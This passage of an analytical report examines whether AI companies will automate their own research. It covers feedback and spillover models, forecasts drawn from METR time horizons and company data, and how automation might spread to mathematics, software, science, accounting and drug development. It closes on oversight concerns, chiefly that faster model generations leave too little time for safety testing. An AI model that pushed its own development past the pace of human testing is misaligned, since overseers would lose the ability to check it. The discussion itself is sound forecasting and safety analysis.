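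In Burtsev's model, delay also limits the speed of the loop. If *R* is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, the effect of a small gain can't double in less than about 23 months, however much a company spends. Halving the delay halves this time. A company could pass the threshold long before anyone noticed, because the early amplification would look like ordinary progress.

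More money and chips can also produce fast progress while *R* is below 1, so a measured doubling at Anthropic does not by itself show whether *R* is above 1 there. Even if it is, the amplification may be temporary. As the easy ideas run out, σ rises and *R* falls below 1 again unless a new approach, such as a better architecture, opens up more ideas.

### Spillovers between companies

Companies learn from each other through published research, shared software and people who change jobs. Burtsev shows that these spillovers can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single company is.

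An improvement of one unit at either of two similar companies might lead to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other. Alone, each company's gains would die away, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both start with one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, and the gains keep growing. Estimates based on one company can therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

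If only 0.2 units spilled over to the other company, the total would be 0.9 and the gains would die away. Secrecy limits spillovers, and companies that discover the same trick independently have little to learn from each other. Ho and Whitfill also mention that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful because they may not work at the largest scale. But if companies sell their best models to each other, an improvement can spread without anyone revealing how it works.

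### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and counting the useful ideas each group produces. If the groups with little compute did nearly as well as the others, compute would be a weak bottleneck. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

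Another experiment would measure how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it does, an explosion might be less likely, since automated researchers may find it harder to obtain new data than to write new code.

Such experiments would be expensive, and only a few companies can afford to test an idea at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will fully resolve the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human teams, which would make randomised trials cheaper. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or twice both. The answers would be opinions, but allocating these resources is part of the managers' job.

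A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that researchers should study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as models' need for large amounts of data. Studying these obstacles would help predict when AI can do all the research, but Ho and Whitfill want to know what would happen after that.

### Why shorter timelines don't imply an explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes the same distinction about the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because that depends on every stage of a loop:

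1. More capable models provide more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, even if compute doesn't grow any faster.
3. More research effort produces more capable models.

Davidson changed his mind most about the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a lot of extra labour. He became slightly more optimistic about the third stage, because some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than he expected.

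Compute could stop the loop at the second stage. Davidson argues that if extra labour doubles the speed of research, the strongest bottleneck views must be wrong. In the formula for combining labour and compute, ρ measures how easily one can replace the other, and at ρ = −1 a doubling would take infinite labour. But a doubling does little to distinguish between milder bottlenecks. It would take 5.2 times the labour if ρ is −0.4 and 4.5 times if ρ is −0.2, and nobody can measure researchers' productivity precisely enough to tell these apart, even though the maximum speedup is 5.7 times at −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2.

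Even the argument against the strongest bottlenecks depends on Davidson's assumption that only labour growth has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right about Anthropic's extra chips, the doubling is weaker evidence that labour can replace compute.

Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way". He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is, but he expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration. He thinks society couldn't cope with that pace.

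If *r* = 0.7, the speed-up would fade but could still be large. If automation cut the first doubling of efficiency from 12 months to 4, the next three would take about 5, 7 and 10 months. Software would become 16 times as efficient in just over two years, compared with four years at the old pace. Progress would be slower than before automation only after that.

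## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

Most of the dated forecasts that close observers made in 2026 put the automation of AI research between early 2027 and the end of 2028. The forecasters agree less than those dates suggest, because they are predicting different things. Some predict an AI that carries out research tasks under supervision, and others predict one that could replace a company's research staff or build its own successor. A few predict superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

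### What the forecasters are predicting

OpenAI set itself the most modest goal, an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company chose and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded the result. Because an intern works under human direction, the definition also let OpenAI claim success even though people still often had to step in. Outside evidence makes the claim about task length plausible, since GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

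OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It intends even that system to work under human supervision, so the company could meet this target without achieving full recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a harder test. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. People could still be useful after that point, because the test only compares AI alone with people alone.

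In May 2026, Clark put the chance of a frontier model that can autonomously train its successor at about 30% for 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. He expected a proof of concept with a smaller model within a year or two, but chose a later date for the frontier because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI had not yet shown. If no frontier model can do this by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new.

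In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Cotra's November extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, with each improvement in the models speeding up researchers further. It also depends on her estimate of a roughly tenfold gain in researchers' labour, which she derived from METR's findings at Anthropic. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, which Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, takes as acknowledging how much the calculation simplifies. Because the estimate is conditional, it is a weaker claim than a prediction that superintelligence will arrive by late 2027.

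| Milestone | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI | September 2026, by its own measurements |
| Automated researcher under supervision | OpenAI | Target of March 2028 |
| AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 |
| Frontier model that trains its successor | Clark | 30% for 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
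| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel | By 2030 |
| Superintelligence | Cotra | Within a year of November 2026, if acceleration compounds |

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest way to produce a date is to extend the trend in time horizons, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. The number of doublings still to come is

doublings = log₂(target length / current length)

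In spring 2026, METR's tasks could reliably measure time horizons of up to about 16 hours, so 16 hours in April is a reasonable starting point. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. METR's November update gives a newer starting point of about 40 hours, which is 2.1 doublings from a working month.

| Starting point | Months per doubling | Horizon reaches a working month |
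|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, April 2026 | 4 | Mid-2027 |
| 16 hours, April 2026 | 7 | Spring 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 | July 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 | February 2028 |

The newer figure hardly changes the result. It may make the dates slightly late, because OpenAI was already running Astra-class models in July. Errors in the human task times matter more, because ErnestScribbler found that they could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At the faster pace, that would move the July 2027 date about four months earlier or later.

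The largest uncertainty is whether the recent pace will last. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on its newer task set, and every 109 days on the older one. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will fall back as growth in reinforcement learning slows. *How to game the METR plot* adds that developers train their models on the kinds of tasks METR used, such as cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. The older set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

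### A month-long horizon is not an automated job

Even if the trend holds, an AI with a month-long horizon would fail about half of its month-long tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and its 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long. If that ratio stayed the same, an 80% horizon of a month would take another 2.5 doublings, until around spring 2028.

Toner and colleagues think highly automated research will probably require AI to reliably complete tasks that take several months or longer. At the current pace, AI would reach an 80% horizon of six months around the start of 2029, after Clark's deadline. The same trend reaches a month in mid-2027, but the stricter measure is closer to a researcher's job.

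The tasks are also less messy than real research. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. Models also did poorly in METR's November tests of judgement, a skill that Newsroom America describes as hard to improve through reinforcement learning. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling while models improve little at choosing what to study.

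A company could split a long project into month-long tasks and give those to AI. This would automate most of the labour, but someone would still have to divide the project sensibly and notice when the plan was wrong.

### Extrapolating from inside the companies

Another approach is to extrapolate from AI companies' own records of how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that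 year.

This extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks are no harder than the ones AI has already taken over. If companies automate the easiest tasks first, the curve should flatten as it approaches 100%. Claude could also lead every task and still need supervision on all of them.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods for dating the superhuman AI researcher:

- A straight-line extension of recent progress in research judgement gives July or September 2027.
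- Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- The group's full simulation, restricted to runs that match METR's findings, gives a median of February 2027.

The February date deserves the least trust. In the group's August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance that in November AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times, the figure the group derives from METR's report. The new median therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs. If the simulation was wrong about 2026 because of a mistaken assumption, keeping only the runs that fit won't correct it. The group offers several explanations for the miss but hasn't reached a firm conclusion. The median also moves later when the runs have to match a smaller speed-up in May.

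Most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it, so they are less independent than they look. METR's report was the biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people who reconsidered their dates in response to the report. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, many of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

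### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research.

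The interviewees disagreed about how far AI is from automating AI research. Those at frontier companies mostly thought the path was clear and that incremental improvements would be enough. Academics more often expected large obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Eleven of the 25 mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two argued that AI can already produce plenty of ideas but can't tell which are good.

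The figure of 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern among AI researchers generally. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who had thought about the subject were probably more likely to accept. The team found seven interviewees by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The disagreement between interviewees at companies and those at universities is more informative, because it appeared even among people interested enough to take part.

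### Why the two sides read the same evidence differently

The two camps at the Georgetown workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures:

- *Explosion:* AI takes over a growing share of research, and progress becomes fast enough to overcome each remaining bottleneck.
- *Fizzle:* AI takes over a growing share, but its work doesn't improve the models enough to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early.
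- *Amdahl's law:* The tasks AI can't do hold back the whole, and people remain closely involved.
- *Expanding pie:* Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

In the last two pictures, full automation doesn't happen at all, so asking for its date already assumes that they are wrong.

Each camp can also explain away evidence against it. In 2025, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, which sceptics could treat as a sign of limited intelligence. People who expected rapid progress could blame poor software tools and predict a quick improvement. When AI automates more tasks, they see growing momentum, while sceptics see companies running out of easy tasks.

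Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to generating ideas, and finally to setting strategy. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting strategy, though TasteVal has since covered part of the former. They warn that evidence about AI's ability to set strategy may appear only shortly before full automation.

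### How earlier forecasts turned out

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, though his median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario's main prediction can't be checked yet, but some of its smaller ones can.

Early results fell short of expectations. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by the end of August 2025, when the best models scored about 75%. One of the forecast's curves also had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, but GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August was a reasonable possibility if progress was very fast. In *My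 AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Less than a year later, METR reported a much larger speed-up than the group had thought likely. By the group's comparison, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was then five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

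Forecasts made in 2026 have more often been too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. It had reached roughly 40 hours by November. After seeing the early results, Cotra may have overcorrected. Clark wrote in May that Cotra thought 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable, but at the current pace the time horizon would not reach 100 hours until spring 2027.

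One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed came fairly close with a much simpler method. In August or September 2025, this researcher guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away and assumed each would take four months. The resulting forecast was spring 2027, about half a year too late.

Simple trend lines have done reasonably well at predicting the length of tasks AI can finish. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting when AI will do research alone, because none of the predicted dates has arrived. Within a year, the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back by several years and then returned to 2027, so a difference of a few months between two forecasts means very little.

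### Grounds for later dates

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that for years people have used each generation of models to help write code for the next. He thinks experiments in which models train and improve other models have produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. If full automation needs such leaps, forecasters may learn little about its timing from a steady rise in the routine work AI does.

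A doctoral student in the interview study doubted that current models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because people often can't tell beforehand which ideas will do so. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the shadow evaluations, was not surprised that the models METR tested fell short on open-ended tasks.

Developments in mathematics have weakened the broader claim that AI can't be creative. When Clark made his forecast in May, one of his best examples was a project in which a Gemini model attempted about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians found only one of them interesting. By November, Patel described an avalanche in mathematics and expected AI research to follow. But a mathematician can check a finished proof, whereas a new way of training models may take months of expensive experiments to test. The case for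 later dates now depends more on whether AI can recognise good ideas without a quick test than on whether it can have original ones.

### The incentives of forecasters

Some of the best-informed forecasters also have the most to gain from being believed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and OpenAI sets its own targets. A start-up founder in the interview study said AI companies have to raise enormous sums every year and manage investors' expectations. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Such a statement could attract investors, but misleading them in a listing document carries legal risk.

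People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies. But a former company researcher said insiders had watched earlier arguments for a slowdown fail one after another. Academics face the opposite pressure. One doctoral student said anyone who raised these ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Commercial incentives can't fully explain the early dates, because outsiders gave the earliest ones. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while OpenAI's target is 2028 and Clark thought 2027 less likely than not. The comparison is slightly unfair, since OpenAI and Clark chose their dates before METR's report came out. Early dates also make the outsiders' own cause more urgent, since the AI Futures Project is calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown. And the outsiders rely on figures that the companies choose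 to release, so a company's bias can affect their forecasts even if they have no financial stake.

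## Whether automation would spread from AI research to other professions

If AI companies automate their own research by 2028, as several forecasters expect, they could turn next to drug research, accounting or law. They would put money, computing power and skilled people into automating one field, then move on to another, and each profession they automated would make the next easier to automate.

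Automation spreads from AI research to another profession only if automating AI research makes that profession cheaper or quicker to automate than it would otherwise have been. Several professions could change at about the same time without one causing the next, because a better general model will be useful to chemists and accountants whether or not AI did the research behind it.

A rough condition helps to locate the possible savings. Handing a task over to AI pays if

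*n* × (*w* − *c* − *v* − *e*) > *B*

Here *w* is what a person costs per task, *c* is the cost of running the AI, *v* is the cost of checking the result, and *e* is the average cost of the mistakes that checking misses. The task comes up *n* times, and *B* is the one-off cost of making the AI good enough at it. Automated AI research could make *B* and *c* much smaller, but it would do less, at least directly, to reduce *v* and *e*.

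### How it would spread

Some of an automated AI researcher's skills, such as reading the literature, writing analysis code and telling a real effect from noise, would be useful in any science. Anthropic expects them to "transfer to the rest of science" and thinks robotics might follow quickly. Knowledge of a particular field may transfer less easily. When Lee and colleagues gave agents 15 open problems, mostly from the physical sciences, no agent produced a paper that met all of the scientist's conditions.

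Automated researchers could also build the training material that other professions lack. A company would describe a job, and thousands of agents would write practice tasks for it, with a scorer for each. This would lower *B* directly, but good scorers are hard to make. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate research ideas that language models had derived from their papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the ratings from the 6,749 scientists who responded. But a fairly small model trained on those ratings beat the best existing judges by up to 27% and was nearly as consistent as human peer reviewers.

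So a company can build a scorer even where no program can check the answer, but this scorer took thousands of scientists to build. It probably also learned their preferences. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. An AI trained against such a scorer might learn to propose conventional ideas.

The running cost, *c*, is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year,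 and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. AI may therefore become very cheap to run within a year or two of becoming good enough at a profession's tasks.

But the price of running the AI is only part of the cost of using it. Suppose a bookkeeper charges $100 for a task, the AI costs $10 to run, checking its work costs $30, and its mistakes cost $5 on average. Using the AI saves $55. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper to run, the saving rises to about $64, and it can't exceed $65 unless checking gets cheaper or mistakes get rarer. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article called the full cost, including checking and mistakes, the "price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a benchmark score. Another reader pointed out that investors are subsidising today's AI prices.

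Early success would also attract investment, and some of the people who would direct it have said which fields they want it to go to. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026, Clark said that Anthropic and other companies would try to "push forward things like biology or medicine or robotics". He wanted to steer the technology "into domains where it's really, really, really hard to make progress", and gave cancer research as an example.

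Epoch AI expects companies to earn more, for the foreseeable future, from agents that browse the web and operate office software than from models that help biologists, so companies may have reason to prioritize those agents. If AI research does speed itself up, they would also have little reason to move their chips to another field until the returns from AI research began to fall.

### Mathematics changed before AI companies automated their research

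djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The problems included the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of all, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

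The ease of checking results explains much of this. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Of all the results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. The model made no progress on about nine in ten problems, but even if every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total cost per result would be only about $1,000 to $11,000.

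In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his that uses a construction from ergodic theory to study geometric spaces. He found the trick in the OpenAI model's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". This is some evidence that a single model can transfer methods between subjects, at least within mathematics.

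All of this happened while people were still directing AI research. In September 2026, Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development, under human supervision. AI-assisted research may have helped produce the models that solved the problems, but they solved them before AI companies had automated their own work. General models improved, and mathematics was one of the fields where a machine could check the results most easily. If other professions follow this pattern, the order in which they change will depend more on how easily their work can be checked than on any plan to move from one profession to the next.

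Solving open problems is also only part of a mathematician's job. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. Thousands of machine proofs could have a similar effect if nobody earns credit for working through them.

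In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, including some useful ones. People could leave that understanding to AI too, but then AI would have to take over much more of the profession than finding proofs.

### Software: far more code, slightly more releases

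Programmers took up AI earlier and more heavily than almost any other profession. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

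| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more code is a very poor substitute for human effort. In the formula used earlier for labour and compute, this corresponds to ρ = −3. With equal weights, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26%. Agents can get past this limit by taking over the later stages, and newer ones have begun to do so.

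Some of the new software also failed to find users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps generally rose across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of those apps in their first three months didn't. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. In either case, writing the code no longer limits the supply of useful software.

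Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) followed 718 firms up to March 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers wrote about 30% more lines of code, but the number of tasks the firm completed didn't rise significantly, and the study rules out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The study also found no significant effect on employment, and for coding agents it rules out a fall in total staff of more than 2.9%.

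These results are an imperfect guide to what would happen elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, and both studies mostly cover tools weaker than those of late 2026. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use. That includes most of the code AI companies write for research, which can be valuable without reaching a customer.

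Computer security has a similar bottleneck. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the difficulty then shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough.

### Science: more ideas than anyone can test

Scientists report smaller gains than staff at AI companies do. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is like having about 18% more working time, whereas estimates of researcher uplift at AI companies in early 2026 ranged from about 1.5 to 4 times. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and both rely partly on people's impressions of their own speed.

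About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to later stages, such as testing and checking. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report on the study in *Scientific American*, also says AI is helping less in the laboratory. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says that tasks AI may not yet do very well still limit discovery.

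A longer backlog of hypotheses can still be useful, because a scientist who can test only three can pick the best three from twenty. But someone has to recognise the best ones, and Evans found that AI judges are poor at this without training on experts' opinions.

Scientists also use AI unevenly. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. Scientists followed up on about a third of requests, for instance to ask for a correction, and did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But they had all enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

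### What slows each profession

Professions differ both in how soon anyone finds out whether the work was good and in what else stands in the way.

| Profession | How people find out whether the work was good | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker, often quickly | People have to understand the proof before they can build on it |
| Software | Tests within minutes, users over months | Human review, a limited number of users |
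| Accounting | Monthly checks against bank records, sometimes a tax inspection years later | Licences, liability |
| Drug development | Laboratory tests, then years of trials | Physical work, patients' safety, approval |
| Social science | Argument between experts, sometimes for decades | Few agreed standards |
| Psychotherapy | The patient's progress over months | Licences, patients who want a human |

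Slow or disputed feedback makes a job harder to learn and to check. Evans found that language models did worst in fields where several theories compete and how to interpret a result depends on context. Senior social scientists were the harshest critics of the models' ideas, and Evans thinks they had good reason to be. A company could generate unlimited practice problems in such a field, but it wouldn't have answers that the experts accept.

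Licences and liability can keep a person in a job even after AI can do it. A doctor or an engineer who signs a document takes legal responsibility for it, and an AI company may not want that responsibility. This obstacle can last for decades, or disappear quickly if a government changes the law. Governments could also slow automation on purpose. Axios reports that Anthropic's research agenda includes the question of whether AI companies and governments might use "dials" to slow the spread of AI in one sector at a time.

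Trust usually takes time to build because a client can't easily tell a reliable adviser from a fluent one. Work that relies on local knowledge can also be hard to automate. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can resolve a bottleneck as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from such knowledge, such as which supplier always invoices late.

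In some professions, customers are paying for a person, so cheaper and better AI may have little effect on demand for human workers. Professional Go players kept their jobs after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, surpassed them, because people enjoy watching other people compete. djbinder contrasts this with mathematics, where a theorem is proven regardless of who proves it. Anthropic similarly says that more intelligence can't produce a friendship in a weekend.

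### Accounting and drug development

Accounting is nearly all digital, and double-entry bookkeeping provides a partial check by recording every transaction in two places. An agent can compare a ledger with the bank's records overnight and investigate whatever doesn't match. Automated researchers could invent a million companies, plant known errors in their books and train a model to find them, scoring each attempt almost immediately.

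The check misses errors such as a holiday recorded as a business trip. The books still balance, and the tax authority may take years to notice. Many countries also require a licensed auditor to sign the accounts of large companies. With AI's help, one auditor could sign for many more clients if regulators and insurers accept less human attention to each. The number of accountants could therefore fall a lot even if the law never allows AI to sign accounts.

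Drug development starts with work that suits AI, such as proposing molecules and predicting which will bind to a target. The candidates must then go through tests on cells and animals and several rounds of human trials. If the early work takes four years and the trials and approval take eight, AI that made the early work ten times faster would shorten the whole process from 12 years to 8.4. Anthropic acknowledges that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

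AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If one candidate in five got through the trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each drug would still spend eight years in trials and approval. But AI would have to learn to choose better from past trials, and it would learn slowly, because an accounting agent could make millions of scored attempts in the time it takes to get one trial result.

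Testing more drug candidates would also require more trial sites, volunteers and regulators. Clark told Axios that today's institutions push new drug candidates through "very, very narrow pipes", and asked how to widen them before AI produces many more discoveries. Building that capacity could take years, so AI may transform drug design long before many more new medicines become available.

Clark would like the technology to spread to medicine next, but accounting looks easier to automate in most respects. Companies' ambitions may therefore not reliably predict the order in which professions change.

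### If broad automation comes first

Epoch AI's Erdil and Barnett instead predict that AI will take over many routine jobs before it can do research on its own. AI could also automate many other professions at the same time as AI research, because the same models do both. Several observations would help distinguish these possibilities from automation that spreads outwards from AI research.

| What to watch | If automation spreads from AI research | If broad automation comes first or alongside |
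|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | Few losses until AI companies hardly need researchers | Large losses while AI companies still need researchers |
| Computing power | Mostly goes to AI research, then to one new field after another | Mostly goes to serving customers in many industries |
| Progress within a profession | Rapid after an AI company takes it on | Gradual, as general models improve and employers adopt them |
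| Cost of preparing AI for a new job | Falls sharply once AI does the research | Shows no sharp fall at that point |
| Public opinion | Changes late | Shifts well before science speeds up dramatically |

The evidence on jobs slightly favours the view that AI research will be automated before other professions. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled by autumn 2026, while Chen and Stratton found no significant job losses up to March, even at firms that had adopted coding agents. But the two findings cover different months, and employers may take years to reorganise. CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, a policy paper from 2025, points out that national statistics lag behind changes inside companies. When it was published, unemployment in the European Union was only 5.8%, although IBM had already paused hiring for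 thousands of office jobs that it thought AI could do.

Mathematics fits neither prediction well. It changed abruptly, while people were still running AI research and most office workers still had their jobs. It is a small profession whose results are unusually easy to check, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Still, it now seems quite likely that easily checked work will change at about the same time as AI research, and that other professions will follow at very different speeds.

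Governments may be able to prepare without knowing which professions will be automated first. CFG recommends testing unemployment benefits, schools and tax systems against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, instead of the commonly assumed 20 to 25. The scenario is a stress test rather than a forecast, and even if AI became capable of the work that quickly, employers could take much longer to automate it.

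The cost of preparing AI for a new job would be the most informative of these measures, because a sharp drop just after AI took over the research would be hard to explain by anything else. Only the AI companies could measure it well. Anthropic told Axios that it would publish monthly reports on how AI is changing work. Those could show which jobs are disappearing, but outsiders could not tell whether automating one profession made the next easier to automate unless a company published its development costs for each.

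## What automated AI research would change for safety and oversight

Automating AI research would make many of AI's existing risks harder to manage, because people would have less time to test each model and would understand less about how it was made. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that researchers at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. But the agents that automate AI research could also do safety research. By late 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were openly discussing whether to slow down.

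### Less time to test each generation

Some safety work takes weeks however fast the research goes, because testers have to learn what a new model can do and developers have to fix the problems testers find. Suppose a company trains a new generation every six months and needs two months to test it. At four times the pace, a new generation would arrive every six weeks, before testers had finished with the previous one. The company would then have to wait or use a model it hadn't finished testing.

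In *Technical primer*, its November 2026 guide to automated AI research, the British government's AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

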